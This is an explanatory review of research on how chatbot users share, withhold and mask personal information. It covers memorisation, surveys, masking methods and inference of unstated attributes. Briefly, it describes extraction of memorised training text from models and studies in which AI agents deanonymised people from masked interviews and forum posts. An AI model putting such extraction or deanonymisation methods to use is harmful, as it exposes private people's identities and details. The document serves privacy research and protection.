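The tasks also differed. Gemini appeared to make the booking itself, while ChatGPT could not and gave users a link to finish it on Expedia. Six participants thought ChatGPT did not need a privacy notice because it had not asked them for sensitive information. The researchers say that both chatbots would ask for names and card details when told to book a room, but that the requests varied between participants. The result may therefore reflect these two products at the time more than people's general trust in outside services.

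Appearances can also mislead people about where the software runs. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' interviews felt safer with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, because "that's offline". Copilot actually sent its requests to a model in the cloud.

### How a model can store a message and repeat it

A model can memorise a message only if the message becomes part of its training text. Suppose a provider trains a model on chats that include the doctor's email with the diagnostic codes, and its filters fail to remove the patient's name. The training software splits the email into words and parts of words. At each point, the model estimates what comes next, and the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more likely.

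Most of these adjustments strengthen patterns that many texts share, such as a name after "Dear". But no general pattern links this patient's name to these three codes, so the model can predict them only if its parameters store something specific about this email. One adjustment among so many usually changes the parameters too little for that. If the change is large enough, another user who types the patient's name and a few words from the email could get the codes back, because the model would compute them as the most likely continuation.

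A database, by contrast, keeps the email as a separate record, and a search returns that record or nothing. The provider can list the records, limit who may open each one, and delete them. A model's parameters contain no such record. The email's influence is spread across numbers that are also used for every other text, which makes it difficult to remove later. The model's answers also don't show whether they reproduce existing text. It might give the right codes, another patient's codes or invented ones, all in the same confident wording.

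One of the computer science students observed by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues mixed up the two. In the questionnaire before the sessions, this student wrote that sensitive details stay in a database forever, so "any other user interacting with ChatGPT could ask targeted questions to it", and that the chatbot might then reveal them because it did not understand that they were sensitive. The student was a master's student who had used ChatGPT daily for about three years.

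Another student in the group described nearly the same attack but attributed it to training, writing after the sessions that if users allow training on their chats, "an attacker can prompt the model to share your info". In the database picture, every message is exposed as soon as the user sends it, whatever the settings, whereas in the training picture a message is exposed only once a provider releases a model trained on it, and even then the attacker may get nothing or something false.

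A detail from a chat can leak only if the provider trains on the chat, its filters miss the detail, the model's parameters retain it, and someone enters a prompt that brings it out. The leak does harm only if that person believes it. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is for any single chat. An outsider would struggle to estimate it, because much depends on what the provider removes before training and how often the same text occurs elsewhere.

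They cite two technical papers by Carlini and colleagues that give some idea of when models repeat their training text. The 2022 paper found that larger models memorise more, that passages occurring many times in the training text are memorised more, and that models reproduce more of a passage when the prompt contains more of the words leading up to it. A message that someone typed once is therefore less likely to be reproduced than a paragraph that appears on thousands of web pages, and a stranger who doesn't know how the message was worded would find it hard to retrieve.

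Text that appears only once in the training data can still leak. In the 2021 paper, the team recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages, not private chats. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some came from just one document. The team had to generate a very large amount of text to find them. The experiment shows that such leaks are possible, but not how likely a current chatbot is to leak someone's conversation.

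In 2023, only three of 19 interviewees brought up memorisation before the interviewers asked about it. One of them had installed Copilot when it was new, typed a classmate's name, and watched it fill in the classmate's school ID. "It's very terrible," he said, and the experience made him wary of ChatGPT. The ID could have come from the model's training text or from another file open in his editor, since Copilot also used nearby code as input.

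After hearing an explanation, most of the other 16 were still unconcerned. Four were surprised and became more worried, especially about emotional matters, work information and social security numbers. Three of those four said they might change what they shared. Eight people felt safe because they had not typed anything they considered sensitive or because they thought nobody could connect their messages to them.

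One of the eight assumed that the system would "disassociate my specific identity with what it memorized". A provider can separate a chat from the account it came from, but a name the user typed in the message may remain in the text. Three people found the risk too abstract to worry about. Two of these three had the quality-signal picture, in which their words can't reach anyone else.

Two participants relied on the possibility that leaked information might be false. One had given ChatGPT a false weight, so a leak would not reveal the real figure. The other said that people who saw her information "can't judge if it's fake information". She was right that a model's output is weak evidence, but people may believe it anyway.

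### The fear that ideas will be reused

Some people worry about losing credit for their work. A participant who wrote short stories hesitated to have ChatGPT review them, in case it used them as inspiration for other people or presented the writing as its own. She was also the person who wouldn't share her account because she thought the model was personal to her, which would mean that other users could not receive her stories. People can evidently hold two contradictory beliefs about the model and use whichever one suits the decision at hand.

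The participant with the Copilot experience feared that ChatGPT would reveal the main ideas of his unpublished paper before it came out. A third participant worried that OpenAI's employees might see his business idea and steal it, which would involve human reviewers, not memorisation. Knowing about memorisation did not always make participants cautious. Another of the three who had raised memorisation unprompted willingly gave ChatGPT his unpublished papers to revise.

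A reused idea is harder to detect than a leaked phone number. Researchers can check for memorisation by looking for exact passages from the training text, but a plot or a hypothesis can reappear in different words, and someone else may have thought of it independently.

A dispute in autumn 2026 involved a suspicion of this kind. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but its function was still unknown.

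Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's reported discovery of an enzyme system matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026), a Turkish report based on the same newspaper's story, adds that Mestre had worked on the system for four years and that his team often used Claude and gave it important findings. According to the Turkish report, he suspected that the discovery drew on this work.

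## Why protection seems important, and why people share anyway

Some people keep ideas from a chatbot because they fear losing credit for them. Before the sessions, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues asked the ten computer science students how important it is to protect sensitive information when using a chatbot, and the students gave other reasons. The team sorted their answers into five reasons, and nine students gave two or three of them.

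### The students' reasons

Seven students were worried or unsure about where the provider kept their messages, for how long, or whether it trained models on them or sold them. One compared ChatGPT with Google, whose targeted ads make it obvious that the company uses people's data. With ChatGPT, "there's no visible feedback loop like that", so the student had no sense of the data being used for anything in particular. The student meant this as a reason for caution, but the lack of feedback could easily reassure someone else.

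Five students worried that people could access the information without permission. Some were thinking of attacks on the model, but one worried that someone who got the student's ChatGPT login could read and misuse the chats. That worry is correct regardless of how chatbots work, because the account displays past conversations.

Four students described possible consequences of misuse, such as financial fraud, identity theft or plagiarism. One of them thought chats would be a "goldmine for behavioral analysis" because they show how people think and what they struggle with. The team found different reasons for caution in the other six answers, but no mention of what harm might follow.

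Three students distrusted the companies. One wrote that "it feels wrong to give my personal information to a big corporation" and added that most chatbots are free, so their owners must make money some other way, perhaps by selling information.

Two students mentioned that people tend to confide in chatbots. One types "a long brain dump" when overwhelmed by studies and career worries, and has told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. The other has noticed friends and family treating chatbots like a therapist, but has never felt the need to do so.

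These counts are only a rough guide to what the students believed. The three students who mentioned distrust of companies the first time did not mention it when they answered the same question again, at least a week after the second session, but four others did. It seems unlikely that the study changed all seven students' views of companies. More probably, people answering an open question write down whatever occurs to them that day.

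### Ten things that could happen to a chat

The UK survey by Malki and colleagues avoids this problem because every participant responded to the same ten scenarios. The table shows the shares of participants who thought each scenario possible, who had heard of it before the survey, and who found it quite or very concerning.

| Scenario | Possible | Had heard of it | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack puts chats, names and email addresses on the internet | 93.8% | 51.7% | 63.0% |
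| Credit agencies buy predictions based on someone's budgeting chats, which affects their credit score | 79.6% | 19.9% | 59.2% |
| Advertisers buy insights from health chats and target the user | 91.9% | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| A chatbot manipulates someone into sharing their banking details | 64.0% | 21.3% | 51.7% |
| A browser extension captures prompts and leaks them | 89.1% | 25.1% | 45.0% |
| A skilled user forces a chatbot to output other people's chats | 68.2% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
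| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 98.1% | 51.7% | 30.4% |
| The authorities use someone's chats as evidence | 93.4% | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 91.0% | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| The company trains its models on chats | 99.1% | 75.8% | 9.0% |

Training was the best-known scenario and the least worrying. Almost everyone thought it possible, three-quarters had heard of it, and 73.9% were not at all or only slightly concerned. Only a fifth had heard of financial profiling, but well over half were concerned about it after reading the description.

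Concern seems to depend on the consequence a person can picture. These two results could also suggest that people stop worrying about a practice once they know about it, but the database leak doesn't fit that explanation. The same number of participants had heard of the leak as had heard of memorisation, yet about twice as many were concerned about the leak. The leak scenario ends with people's names and conversations on the open internet, while the memorisation scenario ends with information remaining in a model, and readers have to work out for themselves why that might hurt anyone.

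People's concern depends much less on whether they expect something to happen. More than a third of the participants thought a chatbot could not trick someone into giving up their banking details, yet this scenario had the largest share of people who were very concerned, at 32.7%. (Malki and colleagues write in their discussion that participants "overwhelmingly" did not believe in it, which doesn't match the 64.0% who said it was possible.) Concern also doesn't depend on what companies are known to do. Malki and colleagues describe training on chats as an existing practice and count financial profiling among their more speculative scenarios.

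Participants were also less worried about staff or the authorities reading their chats than about businesses exploiting those chats. Malki and colleagues suggest that people find commercial reuse harder to predict and control. Perhaps, instead, most participants couldn't imagine becoming suspects in a criminal investigation. The American women who feared prosecution over reproductive health could imagine this, and the government was their main worry.

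If a company trains a model on someone's chats, a skilled user may be able to extract them. Yet 42.1% of participants were concerned about extraction and only 9.0% about training. Malki and colleagues think participants understood "training" as ordinary product improvement and didn't connect it with leaks. That is plausible, but a well-informed person might give similar ratings, because a leak that has happened is worse than a practice that might cause one.

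The scenarios differ at once in who gets the information, what it is about and how badly things turn out, so nobody can tell how much of the concern is due to the outcome alone.

### Concern and disclosure in the surveys

The 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues leaned towards worrying about the privacy of their chats, but many had discussed private matters in them anyway. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), they averaged 63.6 on having privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations and 40.0 on expecting chats with such bots to stay private. Almost half (47%) had asked ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, and 35% had discussed their personal finances. Smaller shares had used it for mental health support (27%), personal relationships (21%) and legal guidance (13%).

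Researchers call this pattern the privacy paradox, in which people say they are concerned about their privacy but do little to protect it. These figures describe the group as a whole, so they don't prove that any individual behaved paradoxically. If everyone who had discussed health rated their concern at a neutral 50, the others would need to average only about 76 to produce the overall figure of 63.6. The worried people and the people who discussed their health would then largely be different people. "Health or wellness advice" is also a broad label that covers both a question about stretching exercises and a description of a frightening symptom.

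Gumusel and colleagues found even more unease in their survey of 267 US chatbot users. The sample was young and highly educated, with 61% under 35 and 84% holding at least a bachelor's degree. On five-point scales, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 2.18, and confidence that chatbots handle it securely and responsibly averaged 1.98. About 61% said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable sharing it, and 20% were comfortable. Yet 47% of respondents used a chatbot at least a few times a week.

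Of the same participants, 41% said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, 30% were neutral, and 29% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to do so. (The methods section gives this scale backwards, but the reported average of 3.19 fits these percentages only if 5 means "very likely".) The survey asked what participants intended to do about their settings and how comfortable or hesitant they felt about sharing, so it can't show whether the uneasy ones had actually withheld information.

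Groups that differ in their willingness to share don't always differ in concern. In Malki and colleagues' survey, women were less willing to share five of the 12 types of information, including personal photos and banking details, but the team found no effect of gender on concern.

### The first session with the students

The ten students provide a better test because the researchers collected each student's stated beliefs and then watched that student work. Before the sessions, all ten wrote that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. Three also described replacing details with a placeholder or a fake value, and two mentioned opting out of training.

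In the first session, which had no warning panel, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues saw no sign that eight of the ten students were thinking about privacy. These eight shared most of the sensitive information in their materials. In one task, the students had to sort seven emails by sentiment and summarise two threads. The emails contained names in 61 places and email addresses in 23, but the students didn't need the senders' addresses to sort them.

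One of the other two students noticed this and left out the "from" and "to" fields of some emails, but had stopped withholding anything by the later tasks. The tenth used the chatbot only to explain a few terms, so they had nothing sensitive to share. Nobody replaced a detail with a placeholder or a fake value, or looked for the privacy settings, although these were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT.

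Knowing about a protection evidently didn't make students use it. The eight students included all three who had described placeholders or fake values and both who had mentioned the opt-out. They also included the student who worried about telling ChatGPT too much when overwhelmed.

However, the data were not the students' own. The emails, for example, came from a public archive of messages from Enron, a collapsed energy company. This probably doesn't fully explain why students shared details earlier, because the materials in the second session were just as artificial, and most students protected details once a panel pointed them out. Growing suspicion may account for some of that change, though.

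### Sharing more with a chatbot that seems to understand

People who confide in chatbots have more at stake. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the United States between June and August 2025. The team advertised a study about empathy, without mentioning privacy, and accepted only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. All 21 had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. The interviewers asked participants what empathy meant to them, then whether it had affected what they shared and how they protected themselves.

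Almost all participants (the paper's term for 75% to 99%, here 16 to 20 people) described the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. Most thought a chatbot could not feel what they felt or truly care about them. Yet almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her grief for her father. It recalled what she had said in earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense. Another participant said a chatbot had identified reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned, which made him more willing to explain what had happened to him in the past.

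Some people saw the chatbot's lack of real feeling as an advantage. One man thought he could tell ChatGPT more because he wouldn't be embarrassed in front of a computer program. Others were less willing to open up to something that seemed robotic. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users they are talking to a machine probably won't be enough to protect them, since these users already knew that.

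A few participants took a chatbot's empathy as a sign of better protection. One said that if a company presented a chatbot as empathic, he would assume its creators had prioritised security, and he would share more personal details. Users can't tell from a sympathetic tone how long the provider keeps the conversation or who can read it. A few participants also felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with the user's frustration, and one said this would make her less open.

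Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy during these conversations, according to the paper's results section, or "almost all" according to its discussion. A few typed instead of speaking because they found it easier to get carried away when talking aloud.

When an interviewer asked only about the benefits and drawbacks of empathic conversations, one participant named privacy as his biggest concern. He pointed out that medical laws bind healthcare professionals, but nobody knows who sees a prompt. But he had also told ChatGPT about his hardest days at work and a difficult client.

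These interviews can't establish that empathy causes people to share more. Participants described their own behaviour from memory, and the study had no comparison group of people who found chatbots cold. Sharing more could also make a chatbot seem more understanding, because the user has given it more to respond to.

### Four explanations

A person making a trade-off notices that a message contains something sensitive, has some idea of what could go wrong, and expects a worse answer or extra work if they leave it out. They can be concerned about the risk and still send the message because they decide the benefit is worth it. Six participants in Malki and colleagues' survey wrote that they got less relevant answers after removing details, and one found the replies "too generic". Another described privacy as what people give up for convenience. Eight of the ten students said, mostly in the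 second session, that they shared or withheld information depending on whether the chatbot needed it.

Tran and colleagues' participants also seemed to weigh what they gave up. On average, they were willing to let chatbots use their chat history in return for more personalised answers (62.9 out of 100), but not their search history (34.9) or email (16.6). Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 24.7.

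But people can only weigh a trade-off if they notice it, and in the first session eight students showed no sign of noticing. Someone weighing the risks and benefits of sharing should at least leave out details that don't improve the answer, unless removing them takes too much effort. Effort does matter, and one student said he normally wouldn't bother, but a researcher who sets no limit on how much it matters can explain any disclosure as a reasonable trade-off.

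Some people share out of resignation. They believe companies already have their information or will get it anyway, so holding back would protect very little and isn't worth even a small inconvenience. One participant in Malki and colleagues' study justified sharing by saying their data was already "all over the Internet". Another wrote that even people who avoid the app are "still hoovered up as a data point".

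Fourteen of the 151 people who gave usable written answers in that survey expressed cynicism or distrust towards providers, but some took this as a reason to be more careful rather than to give up, and one called users "our own first line of defence". The argument that personal information is already online is also weak, because that may well be true of a person's name and address but not of a symptom they noticed this morning. Resignation is also hard to distinguish from a trade-off in the survey data. Tran and colleagues' participants may have been willing to trade their chat history because they valued the personalised answers, or because the chatbot's provider already had it.

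People may also share because they don't know the risk, and would hold back if they did. In support of this, few people had heard of financial profiling or leaky browser extensions, and some participants assumed that an empathic chatbot was a secure one. Most of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard that companies train on chats, so telling them again would probably change little, but they might not have known how training could expose someone. Even explaining that may not be enough, since most of the people to whom Zhang and colleagues explained memorisation remained unconcerned. In Malki and colleagues' data, people who used chatbots for health advice were more likely than others to think that a cyberattack could expose chats. That estimate is shaky, because only about 13 of all the participants surveyed thought it couldn't happen.

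The last explanation is attention. People may know the risk, care about it and know how to reduce it, but still not think of it before they press send. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that chatbot users are busy with other things, such as wording the request, supplying enough context and checking whether the answer is right. This explanation fits the first session well, because the students had recently written about both the dangers and the protections. One said afterwards that the study had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". Some people interviewed about empathy described something similar. One said that you "let down your guard" when a chatbot seems more human.

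The evidence for the attention explanation is mostly that students didn't mention privacy. They were supposed to say what they were thinking, but they could have considered privacy without mentioning it, or dismissed it quickly because the data were invented. They also had tasks to finish in a session planned for one hour, which may have left them less time to think about anything else than they would have at home.

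All four explanations predict that a worried person may paste in a complete lease, so watching someone do it can't show which is right. Asking them afterwards isn't much better, because the question draws their attention to privacy and people can easily come up with a trade-off they never made. The explanations differ on what would change the person's behaviour. A reminder should help someone who was distracted, and information should help someone who didn't know the risk. A resigned person would need a reason to believe that holding back works, and someone making a trade-off would need a way to get an equally good answer while revealing less. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, who might forget about privacy while writing a work email and knowingly accept the risk when asking about a lump.

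### Why indifference does not follow

Chatbot users may care about their information even if they don't protect it, so their actions alone don't reveal what they value. People protect what they care about only if they notice that something is at stake, know roughly what could happen, and have a protection available that they think works and is worth the effort. Inattention, ignorance and resignation each remove one of these conditions. Someone making a trade-off may meet every condition except thinking that protection is worth the effort. They still care about privacy, but less than they care about the answer.

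People don't share everything with chatbots. Most participants in Malki and colleagues' survey were not at all willing to share banking details, photos or contact details, and some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed changed how they used chatbots to avoid saying too much. Malki and colleagues warn against mistaking resignation for a lack of concern, because the two look the same to an observer.

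Some people may still be indifferent, at least to particular practices. In Malki and colleagues' study, 46.9% of participants said they were not at all concerned about a company training its models on chats. If they meant it, their lack of concern is enough to explain why they would do nothing to prevent it.

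## Leaving out and disguising details before sending

When Hadi Nezhad and colleagues asked the ten computer science students how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT, the students named five methods: leaving it out (all ten), disguising it (three), using temporary chats (three), opting out of training (two) and deleting their chat history (two). One called leaving it out "kind of obvious" and wasn't sure what else was possible. Users leave out or disguise details before sending a message, whereas the other three methods depend on how the provider handles it afterward.

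Malki and colleagues asked their UK participants which of eight actions they had ever taken, and the average was 1.4. Deleting chat history was the most common (31.3%), followed by removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%), reading about an app's privacy on blogs or forums (26.1%) and reading its privacy policy or terms (23.7%). Using a VPN or private browser, exporting chats, and signing up with an anonymous email address or pseudonym were each less common than reading the policy. Only 7.1% had opted out of training.

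The 27.0% probably understates how many people hold things back, because someone who never mentions their debts to a chatbot has removed nothing from a prompt and might not tick that box. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users, who could explain what they did in their own words, and found that 15 had edited or limited what they typed. Five had avoided whole tasks. One of the five wanted financial advice but wasn't comfortable describing his household's income and children, so he asked in general terms, got a less helpful answer and gave up.

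Using chatbots for work seems to encourage people to edit their messages. In the UK survey, people who used chatbots for work had more than twice the odds of having removed sensitive details. Participants under 25 had about a fifth of the odds of having done so compared with those aged 25 to 34.

### Exclusion and three kinds of masking

Exclusion means leaving a whole piece of information out of a message. Masking means replacing a sensitive detail with a placeholder such as "[phone number]", a fake value such as an invented name, or a vaguer value such as a birth year instead of a full date of birth. Of the three students who described masking before the sessions, two described placeholders and one described fake values. None suggested making a detail vaguer, although some people in the interviews and the UK survey did this.

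Suppose that a tenant called Daniel Price wants a chatbot to make this letter firmer and to mention any law that might help him:

> Dear Ms Hartley, I rent the flat above the bakery at 12 Castle Street, Ludlow. The boiler broke on 3 November and you have not answered my messages. I have Crohn's disease and need hot water during a flare-up, and I can't wash before my shifts at the primary school. Please repair it by Friday. Daniel Price

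He is most worried about the illness, and he has four ways to deal with it.

| Method | What he sends about the illness | What the provider still learns | What the answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing | Nothing about his health | His best argument for a quick repair, and any advice for tenants who are ill |
| Placeholder | "I have [illness] and need hot water during a flare-up" | He has an illness that comes and goes and makes washing important | Anything specific to the disease |
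| Fake value | "I have psoriasis and need hot water during a flare-up" | He is ill, but with the wrong disease | Accuracy, if the chatbot gives advice about psoriasis |
| Vaguer value | "I have a long-term illness and need hot water when it gets worse" | He has a long-term illness | Very little |

The same methods have different drawbacks for other details. England and Scotland have different housing laws, so if Daniel replaces the town with a placeholder, the chatbot may have to guess which law applies. If he happens to pick a Scottish town as a fake, the advice will look right but be wrong. Writing "a town in England" hides the town and still tells the chatbot which law applies. A fake detail works better when it preserves whatever the answer depends on. For example, one person Zhang and colleagues interviewed asked for career advice and named another college in the same university system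 as her own.

Daniel can replace both names with almost no downside, as long as the replacements still distinguish the landlord from the tenant. In the second session, software offered to mask details for three of the students, but it gave every name the same fake value, so they avoided fake values where they needed to tell people apart. One of the three also worried that a fake name might belong to a real person.

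*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares two ways software can mask sensitive details, removing them or replacing them, and warns that removal often leaves a request that no longer makes sense. Replacement worked better when users wanted sympathy or help with structure more than exact facts. It also worked better for problems involving money, because the model could show the right calculation with a dummy figure and the user could then repeat it with the real one.

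*Say Something Else* (2026) compares leaving private details out, being vague about them, and replacing them with consistent fictional ones, in conversations where a language model plays the user. It favours the fictional details. Leaving details out made replies less useful and less natural, while vague replies were still useful but revealed that the user was hiding something. That matters with a curious colleague, but Daniel doesn't need to conceal from a chatbot that he is withholding something, so vagueness is less of a problem for him. It also avoids the irrelevant advice he would get if he named a disease he doesn't have.

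### How people choose what to hide

When deciding what to mask, the students mostly considered whether the chatbot needed the detail. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe one who kept the names in some emails because the summaries had to include them. Another reread the task, decided that the dates of birth in a car lease didn't matter, and replaced them with placeholders. Even a small expected loss of accuracy could discourage students from masking details. One was pleased that placeholders hadn't affected an answer, and said they would not want the chatbot to become less accurate just to protect their own information.

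How relevant a detail was also affected how they masked it. They used placeholders for details that were irrelevant or highly sensitive, such as social security numbers. One student preferred fake email addresses in a set of emails because placeholders might not leave enough context. Another made physical addresses vaguer in a scheduling task, since the chatbot might need to estimate travel distances. This was less useful when several addresses were in the same state, because the vaguer versions would have looked alike.

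Users made these choices in the session where masking took a couple of clicks. Masking details by hand is more work, and users often have to edit the text twice. Two of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees took personal details out of emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, then put the details back afterwards. One student rejected fake names for this reason. The interviewee who wouldn't give ChatGPT her company's datasets instead described how the data was organised and asked for code to match. This took longer than pasting in the data, but she could still get help with the analysis.

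People also consider whose information they are sharing, although the students disagreed about whether their own details or other people's deserved more care. Ms Hartley doesn't know that Daniel is using a chatbot, so her only protection is his decision whether to leave out or disguise her name.

Some people believe that a piece of information is safe to share on its own. One student reasoned that a phone number and a date of birth are risky together, but that a single type of information doesn't reveal much about a person. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had ChatGPT proofread his unpublished paper one or a few sentences at a time, so that it couldn't remember the whole thing. Splitting up a text may make it harder for a model to memorise it as one passage. But if he used the same account throughout, the provider has every sentence he pasted and could put them back together.

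Another student asked the chatbot to disguise names, with instructions such as "Replace everyone's name to protect identity". This can produce a reply without the real names, which is useful if the student plans to show it to someone else, but the provider still receives those names in the request.

### "Without my name, nobody can trace it to me"

Many people who edit their messages focus on removing their name, like the student who copied an insurance document starting just below theirs. Malki and colleagues found that most participants who described ways of limiting what they shared were confident that they were doing enough, although they relied largely on intuition.

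The belief that leaving names out of a message stops anyone from tracing it to its writer depends on four assumptions: that the account is anonymous, that names are what identify people, that the remaining details don't identify the writer when combined, and that nobody can infer what the writer left out.

Removing a user's name from a message usually doesn't hide who they are from the provider, which normally has their email address and, for a paid subscription, their payment details. It can only help hide their identity from people who see the text without the account, such as a reviewer who gets only the conversation or a stranger who finds it after a leak.

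Other details can also identify people, and a name alone may not, since there are many men called Daniel Price. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's older finding that a zip code, a birth date and a gender are enough to identify 87% of the US population. Daniel's letter could identify him with even fewer details. Ludlow is a small town, and a bakery may have only one flat above it, so anyone nearby could find him even if he deleted his name and street address.

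A skilled investigator used to need hours to identify someone by combining details, but AI agents that can search the web now do it cheaply. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The team removed names, account handles and links from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an agent to work out who they were. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and a wrong one in 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. These users had chosen to be identifiable, and years of forum posts contain far more clues than a typical chatbot message, so 67% is much too high an estimate for such a message.

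Interview transcripts are closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic published a set of interviews in which an AI asked people about their work, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about past research, although the team could only check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other kinds of work, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Scientists may be easier to identify because a description of their project can lead a searcher to a published paper with names on it, while most people's work doesn't lead to one. The 3.4% includes only matches the researchers found and verified, so it could be too low.

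To test masking on transcripts whose subjects they knew, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They took a sample of the interviews that AI models could already trace to the right person and masked the names of people, places, organisations and the like. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Plausible false details worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

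This doesn't mean that someone could trace 85% of masked chats, because the sample included only transcripts that models had already traced, everyone in it had their own page on the web, and a trace counted if any one of several models succeeded. But the result does show that when a text is full of unusual details, its author can often be identified from details other than names.

A stranger probably couldn't identify the sender of most single messages that contain no name. A whole chat history is riskier because the clues accumulate. If the user signs one letter with their real name, that name is attached to everything else in the account.

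### How a model works out what a message leaves out

The fourth assumption is that nobody can infer what the writer left out. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write an email asking her manager for sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model could make a plausible guess at all three.

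To make this kind of inference, software first picks out the facts that the user stated. A model then combines them with what it learned in training about how people live and write, and most of the information comes from this second step. Daniel mentions "shifts" and a "primary school". Teachers rarely call their working hours shifts, so a model might guess that he is a cleaner, a caretaker or a lunchtime supervisor. From that and the rented flat above a shop, it might guess that he has a low income. Even if he masks the illness with a placeholder, the word "flare-up" and the need to wash still narrow down what it could be.

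Any of these guesses may be wrong, and the chatbot can improve a letter without making them. They become a profile only if a person or a piece of software asks a model for one.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a person's profile a model could recover from a single conversation. The study used 240 profiles from a US health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation and whether the person was receiving counselling. One language model played the person, another played a supportive chatbot, and a model then tried to work out the attributes from the transcript. The model playing the person was told to treat personal information as private and to stay vague or change the subject when something felt too sensitive, so the experiment is a rough test of leaving details out.

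On average, the guessing model found evidence for nine of the 21 attributes, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It recovered about a third of each profile with its first guesses and 41% with three guesses per attribute. It guessed an age in 113 conversations, and its first guess was right in 87% of them.

The simulated people sometimes stated facts outright, so the model did not have to infer everything it got right. A conversation about mental health can also be expected to reveal something about the person's mental health. To see how realistic the conversations were, Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The simulated people revealed more about their symptoms than real clients did, but less about their age, sex and education. The model found evidence of the client's sex in 86% of the real transcripts and only 25% of the simulated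 ones. Real people may therefore reveal more of the everyday facts that help to identify them than this experiment suggests.

### How well people foresee and prevent inferences

Seven of Malki and colleagues' participants worried that others could identify them from inferences. One feared giving things away through simple questions, saying "we might not even realize we're doing it". In the summer of 2025, *Beyond PII* tested how well 240 US adults could recognize what a model can infer from a text. The researchers chose 32 short, artificial online comments, preferring ones from which a model could infer only one of eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation or relationship status. After a practice round, each participant read four comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. The researchers then revealed the right answer,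 asked how concerned the participant would be about including the comment in a chat, and invited them to rewrite it to prevent the inference.

Participants spotted 48% of the inferable attributes, only slightly better than the 40% they would have spotted by clicking at random on the five-point scale. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants spotted all four of their attributes, and 14% missed all four. Frequent chatbot users and people with more education did no better than others.

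A participant could get full marks on this score by answering "likely" to everything, so the researchers calculated a second score that also gave credit for ruling out attributes a model couldn't infer. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, while always answering "likely" would have scored 0.5. People who suspect that every comment reveals everything would soon tire of editing, so being unable to tell which texts are risky is itself a problem.

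The rewriting task was easier in one way, because participants knew which attribute to hide, but only 28% of their rewrites prevented a model from inferring it. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds and masks personal details, succeeded with 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms, counting only the comments in which it detected something to mask. It wasn't designed to prevent inferences, so its low scores mainly show that doing so is a different task from finding names and addresses.

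To get ChatGPT's better result, Daniel would have to send OpenAI his original letter. He could avoid this by disguising the letter with a model that runs on his own computer. He could also disguise it with one company's chatbot before giving it to another's, but the first company would still have the original.

The examples show that many rewrites failed because they changed the wording but left the clue in place. One comment began "MBA felt right", which gave away the writer's education. One participant changed "MBA" to "Getting my degree", which hid the type of degree. Another kept "MBA" and deleted "career-wise", which hid nothing. In a taxi driver's comment, a participant changed a phrase about driving people around to one about giving them rides, which still pointed to the job.

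ChatGPT could also miss clues when disguising details. It replaced the name of a palace in Munich with "a famous palace" but kept the ornate halls and the ghost of an executed monarch, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant who wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man kept the model from inferring the city.

To find out which approaches worked, the researchers sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by method. Some rewrites combined several.

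| What the participant did | Rewrites | Prevented the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the text but kept the facts | 74 | 27 (36%) |
| Left out words or phrases | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Used a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Made the statement ambiguous | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Added false or irrelevant information | 12 | 7 (58%) |

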